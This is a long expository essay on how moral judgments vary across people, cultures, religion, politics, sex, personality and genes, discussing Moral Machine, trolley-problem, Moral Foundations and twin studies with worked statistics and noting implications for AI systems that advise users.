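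A difference of six percentage points is still small, and implies that a user's gender explains about 0.3% of the variance in choices between sparing men and sparing women. Religiosity may explain more. If the 0.09 for religiosity is also a change in probability, users one standard deviation above the average in religiosity were 18 percentage points more likely to spare humans over pets than users one standard deviation below it. Religiosity would then explain at least 3% of the variance in those choices.

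Individuals could disagree even if none of the six characteristics had any effect. If half of all users always spared passengers, half always spared pedestrians, and both groups had the same demographic mix, every demographic coefficient would be zero, although the users would disagree as much as possible. The finding that no characteristic reversed a preference is also about averages, so it would hold even if 51% of one group and 90% of another spared the young.

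Awad and colleagues concluded that individual variations are "not essential information for policymakers". That may be reasonable for someone writing one rule for all cars, but an AI system that advises one person has to account for the disagreement that demographics don't explain. This disagreement is hard to measure with the Moral Machine because it had about 26 million possible dilemmas and hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so nobody can separate users' settled opinions from noise. Researchers who fit models to these choices, or who test language models with assigned personas on them, have the same problem.

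### When equal treatment is an option

Users of the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore gender or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to two groups. One group had to say whether cars should save men or women, young or old people, and so on. The other group could also choose to treat both lives equally.

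In the forced-choice group, 87.7% chose to save women over men. In a separate group that could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Because people were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had similar opinions, so we can infer that most of the 12.3% who chose to save men had no real wish for cars to do so. The forced choice made people appear to disagree when they would mostly have agreed if they could have rejected both options. The same kind of artificial disagreement can arise when raters have to pick the better of two AI answers and all dislike both for the same reason.

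The percentage of people who hold a preference is a poor measure of how strong it is. Bigman and Gray found that 87.7% favoured women, while the Moral Machine showed only a weak preference for them, probably because Bigman and Gray asked about gender on its own. If nearly everyone slightly prefers to save women, nearly everyone will choose women when nothing else is at stake. In the Moral Machine, other considerations, such as who is crossing illegally, often outweigh that preference.

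In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options stated that the car would kill someone, while the third said only that it would treat lives equally. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On the question about gender, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 84.7% on the question about social status, though 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues replied that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

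They also had their own unpublished evidence from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had adjusted nine sliders after the dilemmas to state how much each factor should count. The midpoint of a slider meant equal treatment, which was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status. The two methods conflicted on social status, because users had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. They agreed on age, since most users still wanted to favour the young. But the sliders are not a neutral test, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, which may have made people less likely to move it to the middle.

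Both teams found that people usually choose equal treatment of men and women when they can. Their findings on age still differ. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas participants who used the sliders favoured children. The 0.49 for age measures how people choose when equal treatment isn't an option, but it is weak evidence that they want a rule that favours the young.

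### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website had a mode with three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can divert it to a track where it will kill one worker, whose body will stop it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, he can stop it by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to all three.

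In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%). The gap between Switch and Loop was about the same everywhere where samples were large. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied much more, so cultures seem to differ in how much worse they consider it to push the man.

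All 42 countries rank the three dilemmas in the same order, but differences between the dilemmas explain little of the variance in individual answers. If we weight the countries and dilemmas equally, 68% of answers favour the sacrifice, so the total variance is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. The variance between the three dilemmas' averages is 0.016, which is about 7% of the total, and the rest is disagreement among people judging the same dilemma.

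Overall willingness to sacrifice also differed by country. Earlier researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Easterners are less willing than Westerners. Awad and colleagues found the same difference between those countries. But the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West.

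The best predictor the researchers examined was relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was between 0.56 and 0.67 in the three dilemmas. The researchers explain this by arguing that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace. The pattern came mostly from the Asian countries, and the analysis included only about six of them. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

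*Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study from Nicaragua, also gives some reason for doubt. It reports high acceptance of sacrifice in trolley problems among a horticultural population. People in small-scale societies tend to live in close-knit communities organized by kinship, where friends and allies are presumably especially hard to replace.

### Personal force, intention and collectivism

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man's death is the means of saving the five, and the killer uses the strength of his own body, which researchers call personal force. Joshua Greene and colleagues separated these two factors in American experiments in 2009 and found that personal force makes a sacrifice less acceptable, and that it matters more when the death is also intended as a means. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements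 in the trolley dilemma* (2022). Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

Bago and colleagues measured their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if an effect exists with how likely they are if it doesn't. They called the evidence strong only if the factor was above 10. The table gives the results for the trolley dilemmas, and its last two columns refer to the interaction between force and intention.

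| Cluster | Drop in acceptability with personal force | Extra drop when the death is also a means | Bayes factor | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | −0.11 | 0.6 | 323 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 | 9.4 | 690 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 | 150 billion | 2,971 |

Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, both in the trolley problems and in a story about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. Intention by itself also had an effect in every cluster. As with the order of the three trolley problems, the effect of personal force is small even though it recurs in every cluster. It explains roughly 2% to 6% of the variance in the trolley ratings, depending on the cluster.

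The interaction is clear only in the Western cluster. In the Eastern cluster, the Bayes factor was 0.6, which is too close to 1 to show whether the interaction exists there. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 participants in each cluster but fell far short in two of them, because their rules excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people they tested. More than half of those people already knew dilemmas of this kind, and many others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. When the researchers included everyone, the evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster became strong for the trolley dilemmas but not for the speedboat ones.

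Bago and colleagues also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, where people reportedly feel guilt and shame more intensely. The planned tests were inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 1.2 for the trolley and 0.9 for the speedboat. In an unplanned analysis of all participants, the factor rose to 5.1 for the speedboat, and it was 9.8 for the trolley when they used a measure of individuals' own collectivism. Both are below their threshold for strong evidence. They also found no evidence that people in collectivist countries consider the sacrifice less acceptable overall.

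### People outside the online samples

The participants in all these multi-country experiments had internet access, and most were young and educated. Anthropologists have found larger differences by travelling to people who are not online. In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told people in ten societies stories about wrongs such as theft and physical harm. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and two were Western: Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. The stories varied in whether the wrongdoer acted intentionally and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

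According to Medical Xpress (2016), people in all ten societies took intentions and circumstances into account, but those in the two Western societies gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues report that in some cases intentions played no role. In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* (Cognition and Culture), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the example of the Yasawa in Fiji, who judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional.

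Other researchers dispute what this means. Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study*, criticized both the theory and the methods. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) had already described how people can seem to ignore intention while understanding it perfectly well. In Madagascar, people treat incest as a catastrophe for the whole community even if the couple did not know they were related. But they still distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs, including in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. Someone who rates an accidental wrong harshly may therefore be judging the damage it does rather than how much the person is to blame.

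Reweighting an online sample cannot make up for people who are missing from it. About 70% of Moral Machine users were men. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American users to match the national population by age, gender, income and education, and only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed in direction or rank. But reweighting assumes that people who never visited the site would choose as similar visitors did, and it cannot represent a society that has no visitors. In the 42-country trolley study, about a third of participants were young, college-educated men, which might partly explain why as many as 51% would push the man off the bridge.

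Because these experiments vary the cases at random, they are still a good way to learn which features affect people's verdicts, at least among participants. A developer can be fairly confident that using personal force makes a sacrifice less acceptable in many countries. It would be much riskier to tell a model that a certain percentage of people in a country want cars to spare the young, because the measured percentage depends on who visited the website and whether they had the option to treat everyone equally.

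## Religion, politics and personality: surveys within societies

People in the same country also disagree, and researchers usually study this by correlating moral answers with facts about the people who gave them. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. With one predictor, its square is the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% and one of 0.5 explains 25%. Another way to picture a correlation is to pick two people at random and check whether the one who scores higher on the predictor also has the higher moral score. If both scores follow a bell curve, this happens with probability

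1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 60% for r = 0.3 and 67% for r = 0.5. A coin toss would give 50%.

Most of these surveys use the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items. For half the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral thinking, such as whether someone suffered harm. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that children need to learn respect for authority. The scores therefore come closer to measuring people's values than their judgments of particular acts. Researchers often call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, and loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" ones.

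### Religion

Affiliation is the religion a person belongs to, if any. Religiosity is how religious they are, which researchers measure by asking about belief, attendance at services or the importance of religion in their life. A Catholic who goes to mass every day has the same affiliation as one who has not been since childhood.

Religious affiliation predicts moral judgments better on some issues than on others, as Pew Research Center's figures for Protestants and Catholics showed. If the two groups were equally large, affiliation would explain about 6% of the variance in their judgments of homosexuality in the United States (a correlation of 0.25), but almost none of the variance in their judgments of divorce in Canada.

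Religiosity has a strong relationship with purity. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* gives correlations for religiosity and for conservative politics in the same group of people:

| Foundation | Religiosity: r | Share of variance | Conservatism: r | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.30 | 9% | 0.23 | 5% |
| Authority | 0.38 | 14% | 0.35 | 12% |
| Purity | 0.57 | 33% | 0.39 | 15% |

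The published p-values imply a sample of only about 110 people, so these figures are rough, and the 33% for purity could easily be anything from 19% to 47%. But the pattern is common. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* cites similar links between the binding foundations and religious commitment among Muslims in Iran and Christians in the United States.

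In the small sample, gender was the clearest predictor of care, and fairness was associated with liberal politics. Religious people therefore seem to differ from others mainly in their concern about things like chastity and obedience, and much less in their concern about harm.

Part of the correlation between religiosity and purity comes from the questions used to measure purity. In one item, respondents rate how morally relevant it is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. An atheist will presumably call that irrelevant however much she cares about chastity or self-restraint, and a believer may call it relevant just because she believes in God.

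Purity scores are also an indirect guide to views on abortion and euthanasia. Someone may oppose euthanasia because she considers life sacred, or because she fears that relatives will pressure sick people. Only the first reason has much to do with purity. A developer who wants to know how religiosity relates to verdicts on euthanasia needs answers to questions about euthanasia rather than purity scores.

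### The size of the political divide

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which predicts that liberals base their moral judgments mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to all five foundations.

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined many studies. The 33,804 participants from independent samples and another 192,870 from YourMorals.org, a website that much of the earlier research had relied on, had filled in the questionnaire and placed themselves on a political scale. The predicted differences appeared but were larger on the website than elsewhere. The researchers traced part of this gap to an interest in politics among the people who choose to visit the site.

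Most of the samples whose country was known came from the United States. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) left out American samples and pooled results from 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Castilla-Estévez describes the correlations as quite similar to the earlier ones. In the table, a positive correlation means conservatives score higher.

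| Foundation | r with conservatism | Share of variance | How often the more conservative of two people scores higher | Range of r across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 45% | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 42% | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 59% | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 63% | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% | 62% | 0.06 to 0.61 |

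The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation for about 95% of populations like those in the meta-analysis, calculated from the published variance between samples. Across that range, political position would explain anywhere from less than 1% to 40% of the variance in authority scores. In about one population in seven, care would have no correlation with political position or a correlation in the opposite direction.

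National culture accounts for some of this variation. Fairness was more strongly linked to politics in more individualistic countries, and purity was less strongly linked to it in countries with more traditional values. But Castilla-Estévez tested 17 measures of national culture, and none helped to explain the results for care or loyalty.

His choice of samples also limits what we can infer about the world from the figures. The average age was 30, and no sample had an average above 52. The YourMorals.org participants all took the questionnaire in English, wherever they lived. A Latvian or Moroccan who visits an American website about morality and answers in English may have absorbed some American political categories.

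The wording of the political question also matters. Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja asked a representative sample of Finns to place themselves on two scales, one from liberal to conservative and one from left to right. Conservatism correlated with the binding foundations and had practically no relation to care or fairness. Left-right position correlated with every foundation except purity. A single political label would miss half the position of a Finn who is economically left-wing and socially conservative.

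Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two kinds of scale, but he compared samples from different countries, some of which had used one scale and some the other. The Finnish evidence is more convincing on this point because the same people answered both questions.

The moral differences between liberals and conservatives also vary within a country. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas reported that liberals and conservatives resemble each other more when they have little interest in politics. Among Black and Hispanic people with little interest, the two groups did not differ in their moral foundations. *Liberals vs Conservatives*, a set of lecture notes, quotes the meta-analysis as finding associations "close to zero" between moral foundations and political orientation among Black respondents in representative samples. It also quotes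 researchers who suspect that some questionnaire items measure religiosity or racial identity as well as moral concern.

In the non-American data, the correlations with politics depended heavily on the questionnaire. After adjusting for the other variables in each model, they were about 0.12 higher for loyalty, 0.17 higher for authority and 0.20 higher for purity in samples that took the standard 30-item version than in samples that took another scale. The average correlations are between 0.28 and 0.39, so a good part of the political divide may depend on how researchers ask about it.

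### Judging stories instead of principles

In February 2022 the polling company YouGov ran an experiment that asked about particular acts rather than the questionnaire's general principles. It showed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States pairs of very short stories and asked which act was more wrong. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Participants could also answer that the two acts were about the same. Each of the 74 stories described a violation of one foundation, and each participant judged six pairs.

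The political scientists who designed the experiment gave every story a severity score. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, their model says that

log odds of calling story A worse than story B = severity of A − severity of B

A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of people would call A worse. The researchers estimated the severities separately for people on the left and on the right, then correlated the two sets of estimates across the stories.

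In April 2023 they repeated the procedure with 2,321 Americans, but this time they took the pairs from the questionnaire. Participants said which of two considerations was more relevant to their moral thinking, or which of two statements they agreed with more.

| Groups compared | Stories, UK | Stories, US | Questionnaire items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

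Trump and Biden voters' severity scores for the stories correlated at 0.95. Even strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States ranked the stories similarly, while their rankings of the questionnaire items were almost unrelated. The British figure for the two extremes is less certain (95% interval 0.26 to 0.89) because only 4.5% of British participants described themselves as strongly left or right.

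Participants compared pairs in both YouGov experiments, so the format of the questions can't explain why large political differences appeared among the principles but not the stories. The comparisons also required trade-offs, which answers a common complaint about the questionnaire. According to PsyPost, the Portuguese researchers Costa and Moreira argue that rating each value separately hides the trade-offs people face in real life.

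A statistical effect probably accounts for part of the contrast. The stories differed much more in severity than the questionnaire items did in importance, and a wide range of cases raises correlations. Suppose the severity of a case for one political side is the sum of a part that both sides share and a part peculiar to that side. If the peculiar part has a variance of 1, then

correlation between the sides = shared variance / (shared variance + 1)

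A shared variance of 10 gives a correlation of 0.91, and a shared variance of 0.59 gives 0.37. So the left and right could disagree equally about the stories and the items, and the correlations would still be the same as those observed if the standard deviation of the shared part were about four times as large for the stories as for the items.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also directly estimated how much weight each political group gave to each foundation. The weights for care, fairness, authority and purity varied less with ideology in the story experiment than in the questionnaire experiment, and those for fairness and purity hardly varied with it. Only the weight for loyalty had a similar relation to ideology in both experiments.

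The result for purity conflicts with earlier evidence. In a survey by the psychologists who wrote the original stories, 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated how wrong each act was, and ideology was strongly related to the purity ratings. That sample was smaller and unrepresentative, which favours the newer result. But if conservatives consider every act in the set worse than liberals do, their ratings will show it, while comparisons between acts can miss it because both groups may still rank the acts in the same order.

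The correlation of 0.91 is between the average judgments of two groups. Averaging removes the disagreement among the members of each group, so the correlation does not show that nearly everyone agrees. In the terms of the opening section, the case component is large and the interaction between political group and case is small. The person-by-case interaction could still be large, but six comparisons per person are too few to measure it.

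The stories were also written to avoid overtly political content, so we should expect more disagreement about abortion or immigration than about a man and his dog. The political scientists defend this choice by arguing that people may take their view of abortion from their party, in which case disagreement about it would reveal little about their moral intuitions. That is a good reason for a test of moral foundations theory, but it is less helpful to a chatbot designer, whose users will ask about abortion wherever their opinions came from.

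### Why general principles exaggerate the divide

When people rate how relevant authority is to their moral judgments, they are describing their own moral thinking. In Haidt's theory, moral judgments come from quick intuitions whose causes people cannot observe, so these descriptions may be inaccurate. People can instead infer what they ought to say from their political side. A conservative who knows that conservatives value authority may rate it as highly relevant, but judge actual cases of disobedience much as a liberal does.

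A general statement also leaves people free to think of different examples. When asked about lack of respect for authority, one person may imagine a child being rude to a parent, while another may imagine a soldier refusing an order. If liberals and conservatives tend to imagine different examples, their ratings will differ even if they would agree about each example.

Some items go further and name a target that one political side likes better. One loyalty item asks how relevant it is whether someone's action showed love for their country. Voelkel and Brandt (2018) point out in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* that asking about love for a labour union might make liberals look more loyal. Apparently neutral words can have the same problem. When earlier researchers asked people to name authorities, they mostly named ones with conservative associations,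 and liberals were more willing than conservatives to endorse obedience when the authorities were explicitly liberal.

Voelkel and Brandt randomly gave 542 Americans one of four versions of the questionnaire to test whether answers depend on which group the items are about. One version was the original, and the other three each made every item about a single group (liberals, conservatives or middle-class people), so that a statement about justice became one about justice for that group. Participants rated themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and the researchers calculated how much the fairness score changed with each step towards the conservative end.

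| Version | Change in fairness score per step | Difference between the two ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal targets | −0.23 | −1.4 |
| Middle-class targets | −0.12 | −0.7 |
| Original wording | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Conservative targets | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.2 |

Conservatives cared less than liberals about fairness to liberals, but the two groups did not clearly differ over fairness to conservatives. If each side were only favouring its own, conservatives should have scored higher than liberals in the last row. The original wording gave almost the same result as the middle-class version, which suggests that the original fairness items, at least, are not heavily biased towards liberal targets.

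For care, the target made no significant difference, and liberals scored slightly higher throughout. For the binding foundations, Voelkel and Brandt report that conservatives scored higher even when the target was middle-class people. They conclude that both explanations are partly right. Liberals and conservatives have somewhat different moral concerns, and each side also applies its concerns more readily to people on its own side.

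The questionnaire may also lack items on the group-centred concerns that appeal to liberals. *Social Justice and Social Order* (Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, 2016) reports that liberals and conservatives did not differ on principles about how to conduct oneself or treat another individual, but did differ on principles for the group as a whole. Liberals endorsed social justice, and conservatives endorsed social order. On this view, both sides have a binding morality, and a questionnaire that measures it with loyalty, authority and purity mainly detects the conservative one.

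### Whether morality shapes politics or the reverse

Haidt's theory is that moral intuitions shape political views. The correlations are equally compatible with people adjusting their stated moral concerns to fit their politics. Upbringing or religion could also shape both.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, looked at the order in which changes occur. They used surveys that had questioned the same people more than once, in two countries. According to Penn State, the participants were more than a thousand Americans in a national election study, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Analyses of this kind typically fit two equations:

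later foundation score = a × earlier foundation score + b × earlier politics

later politics = c × earlier politics + d × earlier foundation score

If b is large and d is near zero, politics predicts changes in moral concerns, but moral concerns do not predict changes in politics. According to Penn State's summary, morals did not predict ideology, and ideology was two or three times better at predicting moral foundations. Political attitudes were also more stable over time. Hatemi and colleagues describe the evidence on prediction more cautiously, as "some evidence" that politics comes first.

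There is an alternative explanation for such a pattern, which is that the questionnaire measures moral concerns less reliably than surveys measure politics. Suppose that nobody's concerns or politics ever change and that neither influences the other, but that the two have a true correlation of 0.4. Suppose also that the reliability of the political measure is 0.9 and that of the foundation score is 0.6. The equations then give b = 0.13 and d = 0.03. Politics appears to be four times as influential although it has no influence at all. This happens because a noisy foundation score is an incomplete record of what the person cares about, and her politics supplies some of the missing information. In this example,

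b/d = (1 − reliability of the foundation score) / (1 − reliability of the political measure)

So a ratio of two or three could arise if the noise share of the foundation score were two or three times that of the political measure. Hatemi and colleagues did address concerns about measurement, which critics had raised about an earlier paper by two of them, and found no evidence that measurement problems explained that paper's results. If that is right, the theory's claim that foundations are stable causes of politics is doubtful, at least for foundations as the questionnaire measures them.

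Even an ideal version of this analysis would provide little evidence about how people acquired their politics, because it follows adults over a period in which few of them change much. It also couldn't rule out that some outside event, such as a religious conversion or a new job, changed a person's politics first and her moral answers later, without the first change causing the second.

Voelkel and Brandt's experiment gives firmer evidence for one part of the claim, that political allegiance can affect how people answer questions about their moral principles. They assigned the targets at random, so the targets must have caused the changes in how fairness related to ideology. The experiment does not show that allegiance affects people's verdicts on actual cases, and the British and American rankings of the stories suggest that any such effect is small when the cases are not political.

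### Sex and age

In the sample of about 110 people, women scored higher on care, with a correlation of 0.34. Gender explained about 11% of the variance in care scores, more than politics explains in the non-American meta-analysis, but the sample is so small that this estimate is very uncertain. Castilla-Estévez found that politics was more weakly related to care and fairness in samples with more women. This may be because women of all political views tend to score fairly high on care, but he compared whole samples, so drawing that conclusion about individual women would risk the ecological fallacy.

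Men have also been more willing than women, in many studies, to sacrifice one person to save several in dilemmas such as the trolley problem. A woman who refuses to push a man off a bridge may care more about the rule against killing, care less about how many people survive, or prefer not to act.

Psychologists separate these with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the best consequences. If she does not, then with probability N she follows the moral norm. If she does neither, she chooses inaction with probability I. In a dilemma where killing would save more lives but breaks a norm,

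probability of refusing = (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]

Suppose C is 0.2 for two people. One has N = 0.5 and I = 0.25, and the other has N = 0.25 and I = 0.5. Each refuses exactly half the time, although the first cares more about norms and the second is more reluctant to act. Researchers can tell them apart by adding dilemmas in which the norm requires action, or in which acting has worse consequences than doing nothing.

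In two American studies reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, women were more sensitive to norms than men and more strongly preferred inaction. Chinese students and Japanese online workers showed the same difference in sensitivity to norms, but only the Chinese students showed the difference in preference for inaction. In most of these samples, men and women did not clearly differ in how much weight they gave to consequences. Trolley problems therefore do not show that women care less about saving lives.

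Men and women largely respond to the same features of a case. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) presented sacrificial dilemmas to 659 people in Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In both the Russian and the Western groups, men and women judged harmful actions as less permissible than harmful omissions. They also objected more to harm as a means than as a side effect, and more to harm that involved physical contact.

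Age appears to matter little for how people rank concrete wrongs. In the YouGov experiments, people of different ages, genders, races, incomes and levels of education ranked the stories very similarly, but agreed much less about the questionnaire's principles. Across the non-American samples, average age did not significantly affect how strongly politics correlated with the foundations. Older people may still be stricter overall, because neither a ranking nor a correlation with politics measures strictness.

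### Personality

Authoritarianism and social dominance orientation are the personality traits most clearly related to the political divide. Authoritarianism is a readiness to obey established authorities and a desire to see others punished for defying them. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Political psychologists have found that conservatives' higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity can be attributed statistically to their greater authoritarianism. A conservative and a liberal who are equally authoritarian would have more similar scores than conservatives and liberals in general.

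This explains less than it may seem to, because questionnaires on authoritarianism and the authority scale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire both cover obedience, tradition and respect for authority. Two scales with nearly the same questions will correlate, and controlling for one will weaken the other's relation to politics, whatever the causal relationships are.

Measures of motives may be more informative because their wording overlaps less with moral principles. Care and fairness scores are related to empathic motivation, while the binding foundations are related to a wish to reduce uncertainty and threat. Researchers have also linked the foundations to the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite and stable answers. In Western countries, this need is moderately and consistently associated with conservative beliefs, so its relation to the binding foundations may overlap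 with the relation between politics and those foundations.

Traits that concern how people treat others can be only weakly related to the moral foundations. In the sample of about 110 people, self-reported prosociality, a disposition to help and consider others, had a correlation of only 0.20 with how much people said they valued care, which explains 4% of the variance. It had no detectable association with any of the other foundations.

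### Several predictors at once

Religious people are often more conservative, and women are often more empathic, so the shares above overlap. For two predictors, the variance they explain together depends on their correlations with the outcome, r₁ and r₂, and on their correlation with each other, r₁₂:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

In the small sample, for example, purity scores correlated at 0.571 with religiosity and 0.385 with conservatism. Religiosity alone therefore explains 33% of the variance in these scores, and conservatism alone explains 15%. How much they explain together depends on how strongly they correlate with each other, so the table gives the result for three possible values of that correlation.

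| Correlation between religiosity and conservatism | Both together | Only religiosity explains | Only conservatism explains | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 23% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 19% | 1% | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the share of variance that conservatism separately explains falls from 15% to 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it almost disappears, although conservatives still have much higher purity scores than liberals.

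The correlation of 0.20 between prosociality and care also lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for gender, politics and religiosity. A modest overlap between prosociality and gender would be enough to cause this. If women were somewhat more prosocial than men (a correlation of 0.2), the share of variance in care that prosociality separately explains would fall from 4% to about 2%, which a sample of 110 people is too small to distinguish from zero. So the result does not show that prosociality is irrelevant to care.

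Whether to control for a variable depends on what causes what, which can't be determined from the regression because different causes could produce the same data in the table. If a religious upbringing makes people conservative, and being conservative makes them care more about purity, controlling for politics removes part of religion's real influence. If instead religion and politics both depend on something else, such as living in a rural area, the simple correlations exaggerate the influence of both.

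A developer who only wants to predict people's answers can ignore this problem and use the total. If religiosity and politics correlate at 0.3, adding a user's politics to a model that already includes her religiosity would raise its R² for purity by only 5 percentage points, leaving 62% of the variance unexplained.

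## Twin studies of moral judgment

A religious upbringing might explain some of the correlation between religion and people's answers to moral questions. But religious parents also pass on their genes, and ordinary surveys can't separate the two influences. Twin studies try to separate them by comparing identical twins, who have practically the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins give more similar moral answers than fraternal twins, genetic differences probably contribute to moral disagreement. Researchers report the size of this contribution as heritability, the share of variance in one population that is associated with genetic differences between its members.

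### How the design splits the variance

The classical twin model divides variance into three parts. The genetic part makes identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. The shared environment is everything except genes that makes twins alike, such as a devout home or a common school. The non-shared environment is everything that makes identical twins differ, such as different friends or an illness only one twin had. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a study of Norwegian twins, notes that this last part also includes measurement error.

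A twin correlation is an intraclass correlation in which each pair is a group, so it is already a share of variance and does not need squaring. The model assumes that

identical-twin correlation = genetic share + shared-environment share

fraternal-twin correlation = ½ × genetic share + shared-environment share

Solving these equations gives

genetic share = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

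shared-environment share = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

non-shared share = 1 − identical-twin correlation

Suppose identical twins' answers correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' answers at 0.3. The genetic share of the variance is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 40%, the shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.3) − 0.5, or 10%, and the non-shared part is the remaining 50%.

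Random error can't make twins alike, so all of it falls into the non-shared part. If the answers have a reliability of 0.7, measurement error makes up 30 of those 50 percentage points, leaving 20 for experiences that gave the twins different views. Genes then account for 40 of the 70 points of stable variance, or 57%. Researchers may report 40% or 57%, depending on whether they correct for error.

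*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* shows how uncertain such estimates can be. The correlation for cooperativeness, a character trait, was 0.59 among 423 identical pairs and 0.40 among 408 fraternal pairs. The formulas give 38% for genes, 21% for shared environment and 41% for non-shared environment, which match the published estimates. But the 95% intervals were 19% to 57% for genes and 4% to 37% for shared environment. The intervals are wide because the genetic estimate is twice the difference between the two correlations, which doubles any error in that difference.

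### What the model assumes

The equal-environments assumption is that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. But identical twins may spend more time together or have more friends in common. If such experiences had raised the identical-twin correlation in the example from 0.4 to 0.5, the true genetic share would be 20%, not the estimated 40%.

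The model also assumes that parents choose each other at random with respect to the trait. If couples have similar genetic dispositions, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. For example, if genes account for 50% of the variance, the shared environment for none, and the parents' genetic dispositions correlate at 0.25, fraternal twins correlate at ½ × 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.31, instead of 0.25. The formulas would then wrongly give about 38% for genes and 12% for the shared environment.

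Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, could check this assumption because they studied parents as well as twins. They asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents how much they resembled people with various values. Mothers and fathers were somewhat alike in how much they valued security (a correlation of 0.24) but not benevolence, meaning care for people close to them (0.02).

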